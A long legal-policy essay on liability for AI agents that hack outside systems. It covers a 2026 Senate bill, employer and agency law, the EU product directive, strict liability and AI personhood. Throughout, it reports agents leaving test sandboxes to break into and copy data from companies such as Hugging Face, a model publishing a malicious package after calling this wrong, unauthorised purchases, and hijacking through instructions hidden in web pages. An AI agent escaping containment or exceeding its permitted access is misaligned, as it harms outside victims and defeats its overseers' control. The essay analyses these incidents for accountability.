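Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after the hearing. It would amend the CFAA so that prosecutors and victims would not always have to prove that a human intended the break-in. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced it.

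The bill treats operators and developers differently (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable for running an agent that it knows will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face civil and criminal liability. The US and state attorneys general could take action against operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit the hacking offences. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

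Hawley described the operator's part somewhat more broadly before the announcement. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A user who knows that an agent will attack strangers is close to intending the attack, while a reckless user may ignore a serious risk and sincerely hope that nothing happens. If the law requires the operator to know, OpenAI could still defend itself as an operator by saying that it thought it had blocked the routes out of its sandbox.

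The part covering developers would reach much further. Any company that trains a leading model and tests it on capture-the-flag exercises knows that the model can hack, because the exercises measure that ability. The case would then depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so a developer could be convicted of a crime under a standard very close to negligence.

American law occasionally punishes ordinary carelessness. Under the Clean Water Act, a federal court upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor in Alaska after a worker on his project broke an oil pipeline with a digger and polluted a river. The supervisor was not operating the digger, but he was responsible for protecting the pipeline. Supporters of the bill could argue that a laboratory whose model breaks into computers is in a similar position.

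Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Negligence law may not fill this gap when an agent only copies data, because the victim's loss may be purely economic. Senators from both parties argued at a Senate hearing that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senator Hawley compares agents with other products whose makers pay for the damage those products cause.

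Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed at the hearing that the United States has to keep competing with China in AI. That is a reason to keep the burden on developers low, but locking down a test environment costs little compared with training a model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Their position is less persuasive because existing law doesn't clearly cover these cases.

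Bailey raised a more technical doubt. He told Johnson that even an amendment might not help, because statutes such as the CFAA are supposed to apply equally to every technology. A special rule for AI agents could lead to disputes over whether a given program is an agent, and a rule written for language models might not cover a company that carelessly released a self-spreading worm. Congress could avoid these problems by defining the offence by the danger, for example by covering any software that its maker knows can break into computers by itself.

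The risk of prosecution could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, even more than the risk of a civil claim does. An executive who might go to prison over something in the company's records has a strong reason not to have them searched. The bill would be safer if it gave substantial credit to companies that promptly report what they find, and if it limited the developer's criminal liability to recklessness and left ordinary carelessness to civil claims.

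Congress was still divided two months later. On 2 December, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats wanted new security rules for AI companies after the agents' attacks, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement would catch people who send agents to break into computers, but it would do little about a laboratory whose staff sincerely believed that their agents were offline.

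## Liability without fault: employees, products and dangerous things

Even a careful laboratory can lose control of an agent. If it does, the company whose database the agent enters may have no negligence claim, because nobody was careless, and no claim under the hacking statutes, because no human intended the break-in.

The law sometimes imposes liability without fault. An employer pays for a van driver's careless crash even if it chose and trained the driver well. This liability is called vicarious because someone else committed the wrong. Liability is strict when it applies even if nobody did anything wrong. For example, a manufacturer may have to pay when a bottle explodes in a customer's hand, and a keeper may have to pay when a tiger escapes.

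### A detour or a frolic

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, because it directs the work, profits from it, and can usually pay or insure when the worker cannot. AI laboratories already have this liability for their human staff. If an engineer at Anthropic negligently failed to check a network connection, Anthropic would have to pay for her mistake. Treating an AI agent as an employee would therefore add liability only where every human was careful and the agent alone misbehaved.

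In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a man in London. Baron Parke told the jury that the driver's master was liable if the driver had made a detour to see a friend while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own", a phrase judges still use.

An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden that act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers a card forbidding them to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the jury could find that he had done it to win passengers for the company. In 2014, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was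 pursuing a vendetta against the company rather than doing its business.

The agents of 2026 were much more like the bus driver, because they broke into outside systems while trying to finish tests that the laboratories had set. A written scope would not have changed this, just as the card did not help the bus company. A true frolic should be rare, because an AI agent has no personal errands. The closest case may be an agent that does an outsider's work after the outsider has taken it over, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

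Some American courts would make the employer pay even for certain frolics. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the dry dock that held it and flooded the dock. His act did not serve the government, but the Second Circuit held the government liable because such damage was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. A model that cannot reach its practice target may attack an outsider instead, and that now looks like a characteristic risk of security testing.

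It is less clear who the employer would be when one organisation trains the model and another runs it. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the authority liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. In the UK AISI's test, the institute chose the task and Anthropic had trained the model, which would suggest that Anthropic was the employer. But AISI had also switched off some safeguards and connected the agents to the internet, so it controlled much of how they worked.

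### Why agency needs two persons

An employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that somebody else has committed. An AI agent owes no duty of care and cannot commit a tort, so its operator cannot be vicariously liable for what it does.

The wider law of agency has the same limit. It applies when two people agree that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty, and may have to compensate a third party after claiming powers that the principal never gave. Software can neither consent nor owe anything. The word "agent" in "AI agent" comes from computer science and does not imply such a relationship.

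Courts could still borrow the rules on authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a reporter who logged OpenAI's Operator, an early shopping agent, into his online grocery account. Operator spent $31.43 on eggs, although he had never authorised it to buy anything by itself. A human assistant who did this would have had no actual authority. But the grocer received the order from the customer's own account and had good reason to fill it, so the customer would probably have had to pay.

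Apparent authority protects people who relied on what the principal seemed to permit, as the grocer did. It does not help Hugging Face, which never dealt with OpenAI's agents in reliance on anything OpenAI had said.

Courts may instead treat the AI agent as an instrument, as the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* and the Perplexity ruling do. This works well enough for contracts. A Connecticut statute recognises contracts between two "electronic agents" even if no human knew what they were agreeing to. In tort it is only a partial solution. Operators cannot argue that the agent went on a frolic, because an instrument has no business of its own to pursue. But they are then responsible only for their own conduct, so the victim must still prove carelessness or intent.

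A legislature could close this gap by changing the present rule that requires a second person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point to Roman law, which held masters liable for business deals made by their slaves, although slaves were not legal persons. A master owed the full amount if the slave had followed his orders. Otherwise he could owe only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage.

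Mukherjee and Chang warn that, under present law, the people behind an AI system can use its independence to avoid liability. A user who gives a general instruction can argue that the harmful choices were not the user's own. Mukherjee and Chang propose examining the system for evidence about those people, using how strongly it pursues goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. In a laboratory's own tests, the safeguards would matter most, so the result might differ little from a negligence claim. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also look for a way to attribute an AI system's conduct to people or firms. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional under a particular rule.

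### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. They fear that companies could escape any rule that depends on intention by using a program instead of a person. Their guiding principle is that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

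Under one proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program had acted reasonably. They could be at fault for how they trained or supervised it, or for offering it to others when a reasonable person would have known that it might cause harm.

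This would greatly help Hugging Face with a claim that now requires it to prove that a human meant to enter its servers. Hugging Face would instead have to prove only that OpenAI was careless in letting its agents get there.

Ayres and Balkin justify the change by looking at why the law usually examines a person's actual state of mind. In speech cases, it does so because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake may keep quiet. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear being sued. This argument is persuasive when the remedy is money, but it is weaker for crimes, because Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that humans are always the responsible parties, and a human who may go to prison does have a liberty to protect.

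The proposal is also less strict than the comparison with employees suggests. If a human tester had broken into Hugging Face to finish a task for OpenAI, OpenAI could have been liable however carefully it had supervised her. If an AI agent did the same and the court examined only whether OpenAI had acted reasonably, OpenAI would not be liable as long as it had been careful. Ayres and Balkin want to prevent companies from reducing their liability in this way by using an AI agent instead of a person. They leave room for strict liability where a human would face it, but in their worked example, on defamation, they choose negligence to avoid discouraging useful inventions.

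### Europe's new rules on defective products

A manufacturer's liability for a defective product does not depend on the product's legal status, so it avoids the problem of the missing second person. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of California's highest court argued that the manufacturer should pay even if it was not negligent. He reasoned that an injury can ruin the victim, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost across everyone who buys the product.

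The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, extends this reasoning to software, including AI systems that customers reach over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Adding a warning does not make a defective product safe, and the manufacturer cannot limit its liability by contract. A developer that sells a testing agent therefore could not avoid liability by stating in its terms that the agent may sometimes act outside its scope.

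The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but a court can order the developer to hand over evidence. If the proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the victim need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. After the disclosures of 2026, this defence will be hard to make for an agent that enters other people's systems without being instructed to.

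The directive applies to products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after 9 December 2026, and national governments must write it into law by that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It comes too late to cover the break-ins disclosed in 2026. A later update can bring an older model under the new rules if it changes the model substantially, for instance by creating a hazard that the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee.

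Suppose that in 2027 a security firm in Lyon buys a new testing agent, and the agent leaves its scope and wipes a storage drive in the flat next door. If the drive held the only copies of a family's photographs, the family can claim from the developer. If they can restore the photographs from a free backup, they have probably lost nothing that the directive covers. If the drive held a freelance designer's client files, she cannot claim for them, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately. If the agent had destroyed the drive itself, she could claim for the drive unless she used it only for work.

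Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, so a company can never claim for its own losses. Copying data does not count as destroying or corrupting it. Financial loss alone or a breach of privacy does not trigger liability either, though a person whose details leak may have a claim under data protection law. Hugging Face would fail on each of these points, because it is a company, its data was professional, and the agents mostly copied it.

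A model still under test will usually also fall outside the directive. A developer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means a first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, so a research model that a laboratory runs only in California has not been put into service. A laboratory that ran its tests in Dublin would have a weaker defence, because the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A court would have to decide whether a safety test is part of a commercial activity. It would also be unclear how to treat a model already on sale that the developer tests with its safeguards off, since no customer received that version.

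### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. The directive would have covered businesses as well as individuals, but claimants would still have had to prove fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm. That would have helped a company in Hugging Face's position bring a negligence claim under national law, if that law compensated its kind of loss.

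The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The Commission formally withdrew the text that October.

The break-ins reopened the argument in the European Parliament, where Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in an October 2026 debate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI models to exploding phone chargers, which she said nobody calls innovative. She wants the law to cover testing and development so that it reaches cases the product rules miss.

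Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Jahangir names Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps, so the dispute does not quite follow party lines. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. Fines may make developers more careful, but they do not compensate a company whose code an agent has copied.

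### American bills on defects and autonomy

American courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside the rules on defective products. Haykel thinks this should change for agents. Courts exempted software partly because it seldom caused direct harm by itself, whereas companies build agents to act on the world.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so a victim would not have to show physical damage. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

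Most of the bill rests on reasonable care. A developer would owe compensation for carelessness in designing a system or warning about its risks. It would be strictly liable only if the system was unreasonably dangerous "at the time of sale or distribution". The bill counts testing as part of design, but a victim who alleges a defective design must normally prove that a safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the system. Because both rules depend on a sale or distribution, neither fits a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

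The headings of the bill's main sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its section on lawsuits lets individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue. On that wording, a company that suffers a loss, such as Hugging Face, could not bring its own claim.

A business that uses an AI system as its developer intended would generally not be liable, unless the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It would be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. A security firm that disabled an agent's safeguards without the developer's approval might therefore be liable for what the agent did next.

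Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has stopped defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) gives Air Canada as an example of the argument. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. Air Canada refused to pay and described the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

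The committee knew of no defendant who had won with such an argument. The statute may mainly be useful for stopping a laboratory from pleading that its agent was on a frolic of its own. Business groups feared that it would also exclude ordinary evidence about how a system had behaved, but the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces, expressly preserves defendants' other defences. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A victim still has to prove every element of the claim, so AB 316 does not create liability without fault.

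### Tigers, elephants and dogs

Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a person who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. The owner did not intend the harm but knew it could happen. Nelson was not sure he would call AI models "tigers without locks", but he thought the comparison was a decent framework.

The law on tigers is stricter than his comparison implies. An owner who forgets to lock the cage is careless and could be sued for ordinary negligence. But the keeper of a wild animal has to pay even if the tiger broke an excellent lock, because the keeper has brought an unusual danger into the neighbourhood, usually for the keeper's own benefit, and the neighbours have brought nothing comparable. Under this rule, it would not matter that OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox while Anthropic's found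 an open connection.

In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog ran barking at some circus elephants in London. One elephant chased it and knocked over a booth with a performer inside. The judge, Patrick Devlin, found that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. The circus still had to pay damages because the law classed all elephants as dangerous, however tame.

The rule is different for dogs and cattle. Under the traditional common law, a keeper is strictly liable for a dog only if the keeper knew this particular dog was dangerous. Many American states have since passed stricter statutes on dog bites.

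A court that treated AI models like elephants would consider only what kind of model it was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar framework, which Stanciuc reports would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. If courts treated models like dogs, they would consider what the developer or operator knew about the particular model. OpenAI might be liable even under this more lenient rule, because by July it had seen its agents use the internet without permission, whereas Anthropic had no such warning before one of its models first broke into a system.

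The comparison with animals fits less well when one company builds a model and another runs it. The law makes keepers liable for harm their animals cause, and the keeper of a tiger can at least reduce the risk by building a better cage. The keeper of an AI agent is its operator, so a dental practice that rented an agent to tidy its files would be liable for a break-in that only the developer could have trained the model to avoid.

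### Reservoirs and railway tank cars

Strict liability also applies to some activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through them and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but he had to pay because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

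Anthropic's exercises closely resemble *Rylands*. Irregular was Anthropic's contractor, neither company noticed the opening, and something dangerous got out. An employer is not normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but in *Rylands* the use of contractors was no defence. English courts now confine the rule to damage to land and interests in land, so it would not cover damage to a database.

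American law has a broader version for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, and Renee Henson have proposed applying this rule to AI.

Using ordinary AI agents is too common to count as abnormally dangerous, but few organisations test leading models for hacking ability with their safeguards off. It is harder to judge whether such tests stay dangerous despite reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because chemicals do not leak from a tank car that people maintain and handle carefully, and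 negligence law already gives them a reason to be careful. The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's incidents, since a one-minute check of the connection would have exposed the problem. The UK institute's test is a better candidate for strict liability, because its agents had internet access by design and one model repeatedly went beyond the intended scope.

The requirement of physical harm is a more serious obstacle. An agent that reads a database doesn't injure anyone or damage anything physical, so most claims by victims of the 2026 break-ins would probably fail here too.

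Strict liability would help some victims whose own security was poor. Haykel counts five American jurisdictions (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia) where a victim who is even 1% at fault loses a negligence claim entirely. A company with a weak password could easily lose its claim under that rule. Under strict liability, a victim's ordinary carelessness is traditionally no defence, although many states now reduce the award because of it.

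### Would strict liability stop useful tests?

Economists argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Haykel thinks that for AI agents this is often the developer, who controls the design, training data and safety measures.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability can also change how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Under negligence, a laboratory that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run fewer tests. Suppose a laboratory has taken every precaution a court would require, and another 1,000 runs would still carry a 1% chance of costing a stranger $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. These figures and the others below are invented.

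| | Routine runs | Runs that reveal a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the laboratory | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Gain to the public | $0 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss to strangers | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Do the gains exceed the loss? | No | Yes |
| Would the laboratory go ahead under negligence? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it go ahead under strict liability? | No | No |

The best argument against applying strict liability to safety tests is that it stops valuable runs as well as the routine ones it should stop. The laboratory would pay for all the harm from a valuable run but receive only a small part of the benefit.

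But a laboratory can make a test safer instead of cancelling it. If better isolation cut the chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $1,000, and the laboratory would run the valuable tests as long as the isolation cost less than $5,000. The objection is therefore strongest for tests that need the live internet, because they are harder to isolate.

Making only tests subject to strict liability also risks discouraging them. Suppose a developer skips a test and releases the model, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. If the developer pays nothing for that attack but would have paid for any accident during the test, it has a financial reason to skip the test. A strict rule for tests would need to be paired with serious liability for releasing a model without them.

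Some legislators have instead proposed protection in return for good conduct. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would give developers that pass an outside audit a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Haykel doubts that this would work well, because auditors who need customers may compete to be lenient, and an audit can be out of date within months. Operator bought the eggs even though OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorised purchases. According to Tucker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that he opposed giving laboratories a "liability exemption".

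### One database under the three rules

Suppose a laboratory in California tests an unreleased model, which leaves its practice network, enters a clothing company's database and copies the customer records.

| | Agent as employee | Agent as product | Agent as dangerous thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | The laboratory, as employer | The laboratory, as manufacturer | The laboratory, as keeper |
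| Does leaving the scope excuse the laboratory? | No, the agent was still working on the laboratory's task | No, straying may itself be the defect | No, escape is the danger that the rule addresses |
| Does reasonable care excuse it? | No | No, but under the EU directive it escapes if nobody could have discovered the defect | No |
| Main obstacle | The agent is not a person, so it has committed no wrong for an employer to answer for | The laboratory has not sold the model or used it in the EU, and the directive does not compensate companies | Copying records is not physical harm, and no settled rule treats AI testing as abnormally dangerous |
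| What if the agent had deleted the records? | The same obstacle remains | The directive still excludes companies and professional data | The claim is stronger, but courts disagree about whether lost data is property damage |
| Likely result under present law | No compensation | No compensation | Probably no compensation |

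## Can a system without legal personhood bear duties?

An operator is not liable for an AI agent's acts in the way an employer is liable for an employee's, because the agent is not a legal person. A legislature could make some agents legal persons, or give agents duties without making them legal persons. Whether either change would help a victim depends on what a legal person has that an agent lacks.

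### Personhood comes in parts

An entity can be a legal person without having a human body or a mind. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) takes the usual definition from the American lawyer John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person is a subject of legal rights and duties. Gray thought either was enough, so something with a single duty and no rights would still be a person.

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki sees legal personhood as a bundle. Some parts protect the holder, such as being able to own property or count as the victim of a crime. Others let the holder act, for example by making contracts, or expose it to liability and punishment. In his view, no single part is necessary or sufficient for personhood.

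| | Can others wrong it? | Can it owe duties? | Can it own property? | Can a court punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly with fines |
| Ship, in American law | No, they wrong its owner | Only in that a court can hold the ship itself liable | No | A court can order its forfeiture |
| Very young child | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | No |
| AI agent | No | No | No | No |

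A company has nearly the whole bundle, although it cannot go to prison and has usually acted only through people.

A person injured by a ship can often sue the ship itself, and the court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. In the *Malek Adhel* case (1844), the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a brig whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge. Liebman counts ships among the law's nonhuman persons, but O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues say in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that such lawsuits are really about the people who have claims on the ship.

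A baby can inherit a house, and a guardian can sue on her behalf if somebody injures her, but courts generally do not hold very young children liable for the damage they do. In 2014 a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Liebman points out that courts reasoning this way still count infants as persons.

If a legislature gave AI agents one duty and no rights, they would be persons under Gray's definition but not under Kurki's. Whether a non-person can bear duties therefore depends partly on how "person" is defined. A victim has more reason to ask which elements of legal personhood would get somebody to pay or would prevent the next break-in.

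### Four reasons why an agent might not be responsible

People who deny that an AI agent can be responsible usually point out that it has no assets, that nobody can take it to court, and that it lacks the necessary freedom and understanding. A legislature could address the first two objections by allowing agents to own assets and be taken to court.

Having no money doesn't release anyone from a duty. A penniless burglar still owes his victim compensation, even though the victim can't collect it. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) treats the ability to own property as a requirement for holding an AI liable in tort. The law already lets companies own property and could let AI agents do the same, but someone would have to provide the agents' money.

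Refusing an agent personhood because nobody can sue it would be circular, since the law decides whom people can sue. Identifying the defendant is harder. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and a court would have to decide whether to treat them as 700 defendants, one group, or the few models they ran on. Krook notes that if a court punishes one run of a model, the user can simply start another, while punishing the model also affects all the runs that did nothing wrong. Krook discusses a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" with its own money. This would give the victim a single defendant, but the victim could also get one by suing the user.

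Happe and colleagues use "freedom" to mean acting without coercion. Nobody forced OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and a few declined to join in. But the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task and could not, so it was hardly free to stop. A sceptic would add that training gave the agents all their tendencies, though people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Many philosophers think people are responsible if they can recognise a good reason to stop and act on it. However, a developer can retrain a model whenever it likes, which gives it more control over the model than any parent has over a child.

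Understanding includes knowing what one is doing and what is likely to follow. A baby can neither apply a rule nor work out the facts. In Anthropic's replays, Claude Mythos 5 responded much more to a plain statement that a machine was real than to strong hints. It could apply a rule when given the facts, but was bad at working them out.

Krook compares AI systems to psychopaths, who may promise to learn their lesson and then do the same thing again. But courts convict psychopaths who know what they are doing, so a lack of remorse does not exempt anyone from the law. Remorse matters more for moral blame. The philosopher P.F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment is a response to another person's ill will or indifference toward us. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after writing that this would be wrong. A person who did that would deserve resentment, but it is doubtful that the model's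 words reflected any attitude to resent.

The law fines companies even though they have no feelings of their own, so legal responsibility seems to require less than moral responsibility does. But these fines work partly because the people who run the companies do not want to lose their money or their jobs.

### An agent with its own money

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. One objection was that the AI could not compensate the beneficiary for a mistake. Solum replied that it could buy insurance. In a passage O'Keefe and colleagues quote, he says that asking whether something should be a legal person amounts to asking whether it can and should have a particular set of rights and duties.

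In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a new legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution listed this option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission never proposed the new status. Mukherjee and Chang write that two of the EU's advisory bodies rejected the idea, partly because they feared it would help people evade liability. In 2020 the Parliament itself called for a clarification that AI systems have no legal personality.

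Mukherjee and Chang also describe a 2021 proposal by Alicia Lai to make an advanced AI a legal person that must carry insurance. The AI's creators would be liable only for egregious conduct.

A company whose customer records an agent had copied could claim on a fund of this kind without finding out which of several careful businesses had made a mistake. But a legislature could achieve the same result without making the agent a legal person, by making operators strictly liable and requiring them to insure. Most countries already require drivers to insure against injuring others.

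Personhood would add something if having money to lose made the agent itself behave better. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes this argument, citing Salib and Goldstein. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that can take these away gives it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. But according to the article, nobody yet knows whether this would work, and today's language models probably should not be persons.

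A fine probably would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test within a few days, so a court order months later would not have affected their goal. A developer could train its agents to avoid fines, but it might as well train them directly to stay off other people's servers.

AI Frontiers warns that a highly capable AI allowed to own property, make contracts and control companies could use those rights to gain wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. It also warns that a single company could create vast numbers of digital persons by copying one. These dangers depend on which rights the law grants. Letting an AI hold an insurance policy, for example, is much less dangerous than letting it vote.

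### Would personhood protect the makers?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that making robots legal persons would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They feared that people would use robots with this status to shield themselves from liability. A robot could take on responsibilities that now belong to humans, but nobody could imprison it, and it might own only what its creators had chosen to give it.

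Something like this has happened with an ordinary legal person. In 1985 the International Tin Council, through which governments propped up the price of tin, ran out of money while owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that they did not have to pay, because the council alone owed the debts.

Suppose a laboratory sets up an agent as a legal person with $100,000, and the agent does $1 million of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victim loses $900,000. If the laboratory is also liable, the victim can recover the rest from it. The victim's loss therefore comes from releasing the laboratory from liability, not from making the agent a legal person. Similarly, an employer has to pay for a van driver's careless crash even though the driver is also personally liable. Lai's proposal would release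 the creators in most cases, so the objection applies to it.

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, partly out of the same fear. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and legal experts worry about companies evading responsibility for what their AI does. Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, although AI was a side issue. According to Liebman, the law's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, land, bodies of water or "atmospheric gases" (Utah Legislature, 2024).

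Tennessee followed in April 2026. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine. AI Frontiers counts four states with bans, including North Dakota. However, Liebman found that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person".

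Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article mainly criticizes these laws for being permanent although the science of machine consciousness is unsettled, and suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law for interfering with the powers of the courts.

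A ban on AI personhood does not by itself make anyone liable for what an AI agent does. A company whose records an agent has copied has the same weak claims against the laboratory as before. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which is pending, would go further by making the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system responsible for any harm it causes. The bill defines "owner" to include whoever creates, deploys or operates the system. Read literally, it would make OpenAI answer for the code its agents copied, however careful the company had been. But the bill also provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which suggests that carelessness still matters.

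Companies can also shield themselves from liability without AI personhood. A laboratory could put its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with very little money. Mukherjee and Chang cite work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern showing that existing business law can give an algorithm practical control of a limited liability company, which is a legal person. According to AI Frontiers, the state laws already in force do not address this. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from serving as company managers and let a victim pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

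### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be "legal actors", which have legal duties without being legal persons. The law would have to treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, so that a court could ask whether an action had broken one of them. The law would not have to let the agent own property or sue.

Their reason is that an agent can read a rule and change its behavior accordingly. They accept that we should blame the stabber, not the knife. But they think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

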